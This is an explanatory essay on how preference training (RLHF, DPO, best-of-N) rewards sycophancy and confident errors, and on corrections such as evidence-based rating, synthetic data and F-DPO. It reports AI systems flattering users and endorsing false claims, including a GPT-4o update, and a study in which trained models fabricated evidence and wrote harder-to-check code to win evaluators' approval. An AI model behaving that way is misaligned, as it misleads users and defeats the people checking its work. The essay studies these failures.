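# Training language models to reward accuracy over comfort: truthful and calibrated reward signals

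## How preference training works, and what it means to reward accuracy

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins as a text predictor. Engineers feed it an enormous amount of writing and adjust it until it gives high probability to the words that come next. This phase, called pretraining, supplies most of the model's knowledge. A later phase, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Much of post-training uses people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and the best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

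In preference training, people sometimes choose an answer that agrees with them or sounds confident over one that is correct, and a model trained on those choices can learn to agree with users and sound confident. Researchers have proposed various corrections. Judging them requires knowing how a human choice becomes a training signal and what "accurate" means.

Suppose a user writes: "I've got the flu. I know antibiotics will clear it up, so how many days should I take the ones left over from last year?" The belief is false, since antibiotics act on bacteria and flu is a virus. A model could agree and say a week should be enough. It could bluntly correct the user, saying that antibiotics do nothing against flu and the user shouldn't take them. It could kindly give the same correction, with some sympathy and advice about rest and fluids. Or it could say it is unsure whether antibiotics help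 and suggest asking a pharmacist.

### From raters' choices to a trained model

A freshly pretrained model might not answer a question at all. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model reads "What is the capital of France?" and continues with "What is the capital of Germany?" because it is extending a pattern. So developers first collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, still by predicting the next word. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 such examples.

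Imitation gives the model an answer to copy but no information about which of two answers is better. The second step adds that information by having the model produce two or more answers to the same prompt and a rater pick the best. The resulting labeled pairs are the preference data. They are relatively easy to collect because, as Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

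Pairwise comparisons also record less information than they seem to. Anthropic's early raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the training used only which answer they preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its overview of feedback formats that a pairwise choice can hide how strongly the rater felt. A rater who found the agreeing flu answer dangerous and one who found it slightly worse would leave the same record. The preferred answer is also not necessarily correct. If the rater sees only the agreeing answer and the unsure one, neither answer contains the fact about antibiotics.

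A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the choices. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, ties scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

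If answers A and B have equal scores, raters are predicted to pick each half the time. If A leads by 1, they are predicted to pick it about 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by 3, about 95 percent. Training minimizes −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and no particular score means "true" or even "acceptable".

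In the third step the model under training, now called the policy, answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) states it, is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the frozen copy's, and β sets the price of drifting.

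The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split preference data in two, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

In practice, developers repeat these three steps and keep revising the preference data and the reward models, which is one reason to think the process can be corrected.

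### One score for four answers

The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). To apply this to the flu example, suppose that only the four answers exist and that the reward model has given them the scores below. The scores and starting shares are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them and rounded.

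| Answer | Score r | Share before | Share after, β = 1 | Share after, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 1.5 | 30% | 39% | 17% |
| Correct bluntly | 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Correct kindly | 2.0 | 20% | 43% | 83% |
| Say one is unsure | 0.0 | 30% | 9% | under 0.1% |

With the tighter penalty, the false answer becomes more likely even though a true answer has the top score, because it only has to outscore most of what the model would otherwise have said. With the looser penalty, the top-scoring answer gets nearly all the probability, which helps accuracy only because that answer happens to be true. If the first and third answers swapped scores, the same loose penalty would give the agreeing answer about 92 percent of the probability.

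It is hard to tell from these scores what the raters cared about. The kind correction scores 1.5 higher than the blunt one, partly for its sympathy and partly for its useful advice about rest and fluids, but we can't tell how much each contributed. It scores only 0.5 higher than the agreeing answer, even though the correction is true and the agreeing answer is bad medical advice. The agreeing answer scores 1 higher than the blunt correction, which means raters would choose it over the blunt correction 73 percent of the time.

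Preference training combines pleasantness, usefulness and truth into one number, weighted however the raters' choices happened to imply. Lambert describes modeling preferences as, at best, compressing a reward landscape of many dimensions into a single scalar. A rater who doesn't know that flu is a virus cannot reward truth here and will probably judge by tone, yet the resulting label looks exactly like an informed one.

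### Other ways to use a preference, and one way to do without

Several methods change parts of this training process, but most leave that mixture unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The exact solution above can be solved for the reward, so any policy implies one: β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers are compared. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the pairs. It uses the same labels as before, so it doesn't separate whatever the raters mixed together.

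GRPO (group relative policy optimization) changes how the policy learns from a score. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and GRPO rates each answer as good or bad by comparing its score with the group's average. If every answer agrees with the flu patient and earns the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The scores can come from a reward model or from another source.

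Best-of-N involves no training. The model writes N answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Increasing N has roughly the same effect as loosening the KL penalty in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a larger N selects answers from further into the high-scoring tail, whatever traits those answers share.

Training against an answer key differs most from preference training. A program checks the answer, by comparing a final number in mathematics or running tests on code, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of tone. If someone wrote a key for "do antibiotics cure flu?", both answers that correct the user would get 1, and the one that agrees would get 0.

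A right-or-wrong reward gives 0 to an admission of ignorance, just as it does to an error, and gives a lucky guess the same reward as an answer the model knew. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) objects that this encourages confident guessing. Most of what people ask a chatbot also has no answer key. DeepSeek's R1, one of the first models to train heavily on checkable problems, still finished with a round of training that combined such problems with ordinary preference-based reward models.

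### Truthful, honest, calibrated, not sycophantic

"Accuracy" covers several properties, and a correction that improves one can leave the others where they were.

A model's statement is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the model believes. A model that learned from its training text that antibiotics treat viral infections, and says so, is honest but wrong. If the same model says that antibiotics don't help because it has learned that raters like that answer, its statement is true but not honest. *Representation Engineering* (2023) sorts false statements into failures of capability, where the model's belief is wrong, and dishonesty, where the model believes the truth but says something else.

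*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compared what models say under pressure to lie with what they say when a prompt simply asks for their belief. The highly capable models tended to get over 70 percent of the belief questions right, but no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be less honest (a rank correlation of about −0.6). The models date from early 2025 and the percentages will have changed since, but the results show that a model can know more facts without being more likely to state them under pressure.

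All of this assumes that researchers can find out what a model believes. Sometimes they can read it from the model's internal workings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no working definition when they can't. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) instead assumes that a wrong answer to an ordinary trivia question is more likely to be an invention than a false belief the model has learned. That seems reasonable for trivia, but much less so for popular misconceptions, such as the one in the flu example.

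A model is calibrated if, for example, the claims it makes with 70 percent confidence turn out right 70 percent of the time. Measuring this doesn't require a theory of what the model believes. Damani and colleagues trained two versions of the same small model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0 and 62.1 percent, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 0.37 for the first and 0.03 for the second. The second model's reward included a proper scoring rule, which gives the best score, on average, when the stated probability is the true one. Even a perfectly calibrated model may not help a user tell which answers to trust, as when it is right on 40 percent of questions and attaches "40 percent" to every answer.

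*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) includes some of this in honesty, which it defines as self-knowledge (knowing what one knows and doesn't) together with self-expression. The unsure flu answer shows why it helps to keep the terms separate. "I'm not sure" is honest if the model lacks the fact, but it is a small lie if the model has the fact and is avoiding an argument, even though the answer contains no false claim about antibiotics.

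Sycophancy means endorsing a user's view when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. Shapira and colleagues measure it as the average rate at which a model endorses the user's stance on prompts where that stance is false. They mean to exclude errors the model makes even when the user has signaled no opinion, but the measure alone doesn't quite do this. A model that tells everyone antibiotics cure flu is ignorant rather than sycophantic, yet it would score as sycophantic whenever the user shares the mistake. Separating the two requires asking the same question again without the user's opinion. A habit of agreeing can also go unnoticed, because a model that always agrees with users looks truthful as long as they are right.

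### Kindness and false comfort

Some researchers stretch "sycophancy" to include emotional validation and generous praise, even when nobody has said anything false. Using this broader definition to correct a reward is risky, because a penalty meant to discourage agreement could also discourage warmth.

The kind flu answer and the blunt one make the same claim about antibiotics but differ in tone. The agreeing answer may feel as nice to read as the kind one, but it achieves this by changing the claim. A workable test is to remove the sympathy and see what claims remain. Lambert gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one opens with "You'll be fine" and tells the person to practice and stop overthinking it. The warm one calls the situation stressful, suggests a single run-through, and recommends rest. The blunt reply contains an unsupported reassurance,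 while the warm one makes no claim about how the talk will go.

After a flawed update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o treated a user's claim to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" as something powerful and real. It could have replied just as gently without endorsing the claim.

In harder, in-between cases, a correction can contain no false sentences but be so padded with phrases like "everyone's body is different" that the patient takes the pills anyway. Such a correction fails to get the fact across, and a cold tone is only one way to fix that.

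### Where the pipeline can be changed

Developers can start with the labels, which depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. A pharmacist comparing the flu answers would choose differently from the patient, and a rater told to judge accuracy separately from tone would give different labels from one asked which answer is better. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the replies. Someone who has just claimed that antibiotics cure flu may not judge a correction fairly.

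Developers can also keep the labels and change the reward, by penalizing answers that endorse the user's stance or adding credit for claims that the evidence supports. Or they can change the form of the answer, because an ordinary reply doesn't state a confidence level that a calibration reward could score. If the model has to state its confidence, or may decline to answer, the reward can depend on whether the confidence was justified and the refusal sensible.

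A rising score from the reward model used in training is weak evidence of improvement, as Anthropic's split-data experiment showed. For the flu patient, a better test is to ask about antibiotics twice, with and without the confident claim, and see whether the answer changes.

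## How comfort gets into the reward

A reward model learns from raters' choices, so if it scores agreement highly, those choices are the first thing to examine. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did so in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, after finding that five assistants of the time all tended to side with their users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer on 32 percent of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86 percent, more often from right to wrong than the reverse. Those models are long out of date, but the researchers also had some of the preference data used to train Anthropic's models and could check what raters had favored.

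### What raters choose

They drew 15,000 pairs of answers from the data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more empathetic, and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from those comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

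Here φ_i is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they tie. The weight α_i measures how much the feature counts. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the single score split into named parts. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about the same as the roughly 72 percent for a large reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

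Even the strongest single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by only about 6 percentage points, as from 50 to 56 percent. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone predicted choices better in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful answers, so their preference for agreement causes trouble only when agreement and truth conflict. GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful without an answer key, so the analysis holds truth constant only as far as GPT-4 could recognize it.

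Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared an answer that persuasively agrees with two kinds of correction, a bare one ("I don't think that's right") and one that explains the mistake. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45 percent of the time.

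Five crowd-workers without internet access also judged each pair of answers, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers expected their judgments to be more reliable because none of them had written the prompt.

I would not read the 95 percent as a taste for falsehood.

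The bare corrections gave no reasons, so part of that result is a preference for a full paragraph over a single line. The agreeing answers also had an advantage because of how they were chosen. The researchers told a model to write convincing falsehoods, sampled 4,096 for each misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They did not select the corrections this way. The "hardest" misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. They include "learning foreign languages improves your critical thinking", which is at least debatable, and the researchers acknowledge that a few of the statements may be factual.

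In a further test, the researchers put a short exchange before the conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant promises them. The same reward model then picked less sycophantic answers, which suggests that it could detect truthful answers better than its ordinary scores reflected.

### Confident wording and hidden errors

A rater who can't check a claim may judge it by how sure it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first measured how much factual errors lowered an answer's overall score. One group of crowd-workers marked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

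The error marks were also flawed. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers a text that the model had written for a different request. These texts were off topic but no less factual, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked them down for factual errors, perhaps because a bad first impression affected their other judgments.

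In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error and compared their marks with the crowd's. The crowd generally missed factual errors, especially when the text was assertive. The crowd reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and contained fewer claims.

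Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't show that an assertive tone raises scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own marks is stronger evidence, although they weren't entirely neutral judges of their own experiment. If raters miss errors in confident prose, the preference data will contain confident errors labeled as preferred, and reward models do favor stated confidence.

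### When a model trains on approval

The answers discussed so far had not been optimized against the raters' weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when training optimizes answers in this way. In the main task, a small model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned twice as much for a correct decision.

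The researchers trained the model against two rewards. One came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, and the other from human judgments of arguments about such passages. They also trained a second model to write programs. A pilot study had shown that people check programs with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. Students then had ten minutes to judge each program.

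| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

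Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the results there. In the second row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options.

Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. On the reading questions, the trained model cherry-picked evidence or made it up, and its arguments were consistent but false. The programs became harder to read and lacked the mistakes that people usually check for.

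The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even then, and the evaluators had little time and would presumably have caught more errors with more of it. But ordinary raters also work under time pressure, and the Chatbot Arena data was a standard source of preferences. The users in this experiment had no opinion for the model to flatter, so the result is about persuasiveness rather than sycophancy, though the harm to someone relying on the answer is much the same.

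### How a small bias grows

Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open models at different stages of training and found two sycophantic behaviors with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models fresh from pretraining and present in every post-trained one. Supervised fine-tuning could be partly responsible, so this result doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

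Shapira and colleagues ask when optimizing a reward makes a model that sometimes agrees with false claims agree with them more often. Suppose every answer to a prompt either agrees with the user's false claim (A = 1) or corrects it (A = 0). Let r be the reward and s = 1/β the strength of optimization, where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. For example, β = 0.25 gives s = 4.

As in the flu example, the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^{sr} and rescales so that the total is 1. It follows that

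$$\text{agreement after} - \text{agreement before} = \frac{\text{Cov}(A,\, e^{sr})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{sr}]}$$

with the covariance and the average taken over the answers the model gave before training. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers have larger multipliers, on average, than correcting ones. Then agreement goes up. If correcting answers have the larger multipliers, it goes down.

Say 30 percent of the original answers agree with the false claim. Every agreeing answer scores 1.0, every correction scores 0.5, and the strength is 2. The multipliers are e^2 ≈ 7.39 for agreement and e^1 ≈ 2.72 for correction, so the new share of agreeing answers is

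$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.39}{0.3 \times 7.39 + 0.7 \times 2.72} \approx 0.54$$

Agreement rises from 30 to about 54 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.5 means raters pick the agreeing answer only 62 percent of the time. The table below repeats the calculation at other strengths and adds a weaker bias of 56 percent, the size of the largest single effect in Sharma and colleagues' data.

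| Optimization strength | Agreement if raters favor it 56% of the time | Agreement if raters favor it 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 35% | 41% |
| 2 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 53% | 76% |
| 8 | 75% | 96% |

Every row has the same bias but a different amount of optimization pressure on it. The objective rewards the model for giving the higher-scoring answer every time, so training doesn't reproduce the raters' 56-to-44 split.

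The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the false claim before optimization. If it had agreed only 1 percent of the time, the reward from the worked example would have raised that to just under 3 percent. When a model already answers firmly whatever the user thinks, there is little agreement for optimization to amplify.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

When optimization is weak, the covariance condition becomes simpler. Agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap, which is 0.5 in the worked example.

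Under strong optimization, average scores can be a poor guide to which answers become more common, because the multiplier e^{sr} gives enormous weight to rare, very high scores. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreement has the higher average, and at a strength of 0.5 its share of answers rises from 30 to 34 percent. At a strength of 2, the high-scoring corrections dominate and agreement falls to 7 percent. A few very charming false answers can dominate in the same way, even if false answers score lower on average.

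The gap comes only from comparisons in the preference data between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, because comparing two agreeing answers doesn't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a mixed pair with probability p, the difference in scores under the Bradley-Terry formula is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs is the mixed-pair bias statistic, which equals the mean reward gap if the formula describes the raters correctly.

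This can give a different result from counting which side wins more often. For example, if nine agreeing answers in ten beat a correction 60 percent of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1 percent of the time, agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds is about −0.1, because the tenth answer's large disadvantage outweighs the small advantages of the other nine, so weak optimization would reduce agreement.

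If Bradley-Terry describes the raters badly, the statistic is no longer guaranteed to have the same sign as the gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive bias still produces a positive gap if the bias is large enough compared with the formula's average error on mixed pairs.

Balancing the topics in the data won't remove a bias toward agreeing with users. Raters could favor agreement with users on both sides of a dispute, and the reward model would then learn to reward agreement whichever side the user takes. Raters might favor agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake.

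The theory assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and an optimizer that reaches the exact optimum. Real training has none of these. The effect is easy to see in best-of-N sampling, which needs no ideal optimizer. If 30 percent of answers agree and each of them outscores every correction, best-of-N selects an agreeing answer whenever the N samples include at least one. That happens 76 percent of the time with four samples and more than 99 percent of the time with sixteen.

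### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and this share was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

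On most prompts, these reward models scored the correction higher, which fits what Sharma and colleagues saw in human raters. The exceptions are common enough to matter, but their exact share is uncertain. The researchers got the two kinds of answer by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and they didn't control for length or warmth, so some of the gap may reflect an encouraging style. One of the prompts they print asks for the model's favorite color, where it's hard to say what a correction would be. These reward models are also much smaller than the ones companies often use.

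They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap, had a different model answer them, and applied best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and fell on those where it had favored correction. Some of this was bound to happen because they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the answers, but the result does show that the gap carries over to answers that a different model wrote without special instructions.

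This also helps explain an awkward result from Sharma and colleagues, who found that best-of-N with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. Average sycophancy can fall because the reward model scores corrections higher on most prompts, while the same optimization increases it on the rest. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase.

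### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. For example, it endorsed a user's claim to be a "prophet". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

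OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the next day. The company said that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to help shape the model, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. As a result, the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

In its second, more specific account on May 2, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on those thumbs ratings, alongside changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

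A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 1.0 higher than corrections. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.4, corrections still lead by 0.1, and at a strength of 4 agreement falls from 30 to 22 percent. If the weight is 0.6, agreement leads by 0.1 and rises to 39 percent instead. A modest change in weighting can therefore reverse the direction of training. Thumbs ratings are also an obvious way for a preference for agreement to enter the reward, because the person rating the answer is the one whose belief it confirms or corrects. However, OpenAI published no measurements that would separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes.

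OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favorable numbers. A trial that measures how much users like a model can't be expected to detect that it has become too eager to please. None of OpenAI's launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy, although Sharma and colleagues had published such a test in 2023.

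## Changing the preference data: who judges, what they are asked and which pairs they see

A reward model learns its bias toward agreement from raters' choices, so the most direct correction is to change the preference data. Developers can ask raters a different question, write the pairs themselves, overrule labels that favor a false answer, or find a judge who is better able to tell which answer is true.

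### Asking raters what the evidence supports

A rater who doesn't know whether antibiotics cure flu can still tell whether a quoted passage supports that claim. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) based their rating scheme on this. They trained GPT-3 to search the web, copy passages from the sites it visited, and write an answer that cites them. Without doing their own research, raters judged whether each claim had support from a reliable reference or was common knowledge.

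In the full procedure, a rater scored the trustworthiness of the sources behind the first answer, marked how well the evidence supported each claim, and did the same for the second answer. The rater then compared the two answers on unsupported information, usefulness and coherence before giving an overall verdict. The instructions for that verdict put unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question.

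The reward model was trained only on the overall verdicts, so the separate questions could affect training only by making raters think about evidence before they chose. The researchers tried a version that also predicted some of the other ratings, but it wasn't significantly more accurate. Accuracy here meant agreement with the overall verdicts, so the test couldn't show whether the extra ratings would have made the scores follow the evidence more closely.

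On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the best WebGPT model's answers were true 75 percent of the time and both true and informative 54 percent of the time. It did better than GPT-3, but it also had web access and human demonstrations to copy, so the improvement wasn't due to the rating scheme alone. The rating also took a lot of time, about ten minutes per comparison and roughly 3,600 hours for all 21,500. Most of the raters had university degrees. Even so, two raters agreed only 73 percent of the time.

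Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, used the separate judgments in training. Their DeepMind model, GopherCite, attached a word-for-word quote to its answer. Raters marked whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning the quote convinced them that the whole answer was true. Then they picked the answer they preferred. The reward model learned to predict all three judgments. Telling the flu patient that a week of antibiotics should be enough might be marked plausible, but to be marked supported it would need a quote showing that antibiotics work on flu.

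GopherCite's answers were both plausible and supported for 80 percent of a set of factual questions and 67 percent of a set asking for explanations. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) introduced Sparrow, a dialogue agent that extended the use of quoted evidence to conversation. Sparrow wrote its own search query, and the interface could show the Google results next to its reply.

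An answer can be supported by the evidence it cites and still be false. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could choose misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. They told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, but this helps only when the rater already knows. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing. In one of their examples, WebGPT relied on an unreliable source and endorsed the idea that thinking can make a wish come true. It also tended to accept the assumptions in a question, which is a problem when someone asks how many days to take antibiotics for flu, because antibiotics don't treat flu.

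Expert raters would catch some of this because they can judge the source as well as the quote. Nakano and colleagues note that checking an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. But a pharmacist who labels the flu answers well has no such advantage on questions about tax law, so a developer would need many kinds of expert, whose time costs more than that of other raters.

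### Varying the user's opinion while the truth stays fixed

Developers can avoid raters by writing prompts whose correct answers they already know. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned labeled examples from 17 public language datasets into claims. If a dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive, a program can write one claim that it is positive and another that it isn't. A template then introduces a user, such as a 69-year-old Stanford professor with a doctorate in linguistics, who agrees or disagrees with the claim and asks whether the model agrees.

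The correct response depends only on the claim. If the user is right half the time, a model that always agrees or always disagrees with the user gets half the examples wrong. The researchers used these examples in supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce the correct choice. The same prompts could supply preference pairs, with the correct choice preferred.

This works only if the model knows whether the claim is true. Otherwise, the correct response seems to agree with the user at random, and the model may learn to answer at random too. The researchers therefore asked each model about the claims without the user's opinion and dropped those it got wrong. A 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically when trained without this filter, but scored almost perfectly when trained with it on a test in which users endorsed absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446.

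Before training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all false sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user endorsed them. Training fixed this in the larger models, but the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, began to agree with every false sum. On questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, the trained models repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10 percent less often.

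Every sum in the test was false, so a model that had learned to disagree with all sums would have scored 100 percent. Wei and colleagues considered adding correct sums but found that the models couldn't reliably recognize them even when the prompt included no user opinion. The training data did include true claims, which makes it less likely that the models learned to disagree with everything, but the test can't rule this out for arithmetic.

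The method takes little compute. Training took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and 6 hours on 512 chips for the largest, with no loss on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the method covers a narrow range of cases, because the training examples and the tests both asked the model to choose between two lettered options after a user had stated an opinion. A model could do well by learning to ignore the sentence that begins "I agree with the claim". The flu patient, by contrast, offers no options and assumes the false belief when asking about dosage.

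Wang (2024), in *Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures*, reports that synthetic data also raised accuracy and reduced sycophancy in an experiment with GPT-4o. The test had only 100 true-or-false questions, so a measured rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. It is again unclear whether an improvement on this question format would carry over to ordinary conversation.

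### Reversing labels that favor the false answer

Developers can reuse the answers in their large existing collections of preference pairs and correct the bad preference labels. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) does this with F-DPO, a version of DPO. Each answer gets a label h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination, meaning a false or invented claim. If the preferred answer has h = 1 and the rejected one has h = 0, a program swaps them. If both have the same h, the original preference stands.

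F-DPO then trains on the pairs with the loss

$$L = -\log \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big), \qquad \Delta h = h_{\text{rejected}} - h_{\text{chosen}}$$

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi(\text{rejected})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}$$

Here m measures how far training has moved the policy from the frozen copy toward the chosen answer. It starts at 0. After the swaps, Δh is 1 when the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is false. Otherwise Δh is 0, and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

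Suppose a rater preferred the answer that agreed with the flu patient to the blunt correction. The agreeing answer has h = 1 and the correction has h = 0, so Δh = −1 and the program swaps them, making the correction the chosen answer and Δh = 1. With the recommended λ = 100 and an assumed β = 0.1, F-DPO gives the swapped pair a loss of −log sigmoid(−10) ≈ 10 at the start of training, compared with −log sigmoid(0) ≈ 0.69 under ordinary DPO.

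What matters for training is how hard the loss pushes the policy toward the correction. That push is proportional to sigmoid(β(λΔh − m)), which has a maximum of 1:

| Movement toward the correction, m | Push with λ = 0 (ordinary DPO) | Push with λ = 20 | Push with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 100 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.50 |

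In ordinary DPO, the push weakens early. With λ = 100, it stays near full strength until m approaches 100, so pairs that differ in factuality influence training much more than pairs that differ only in style or usefulness. For a long answer, 100 is less extreme than it looks, because m is summed over every word.

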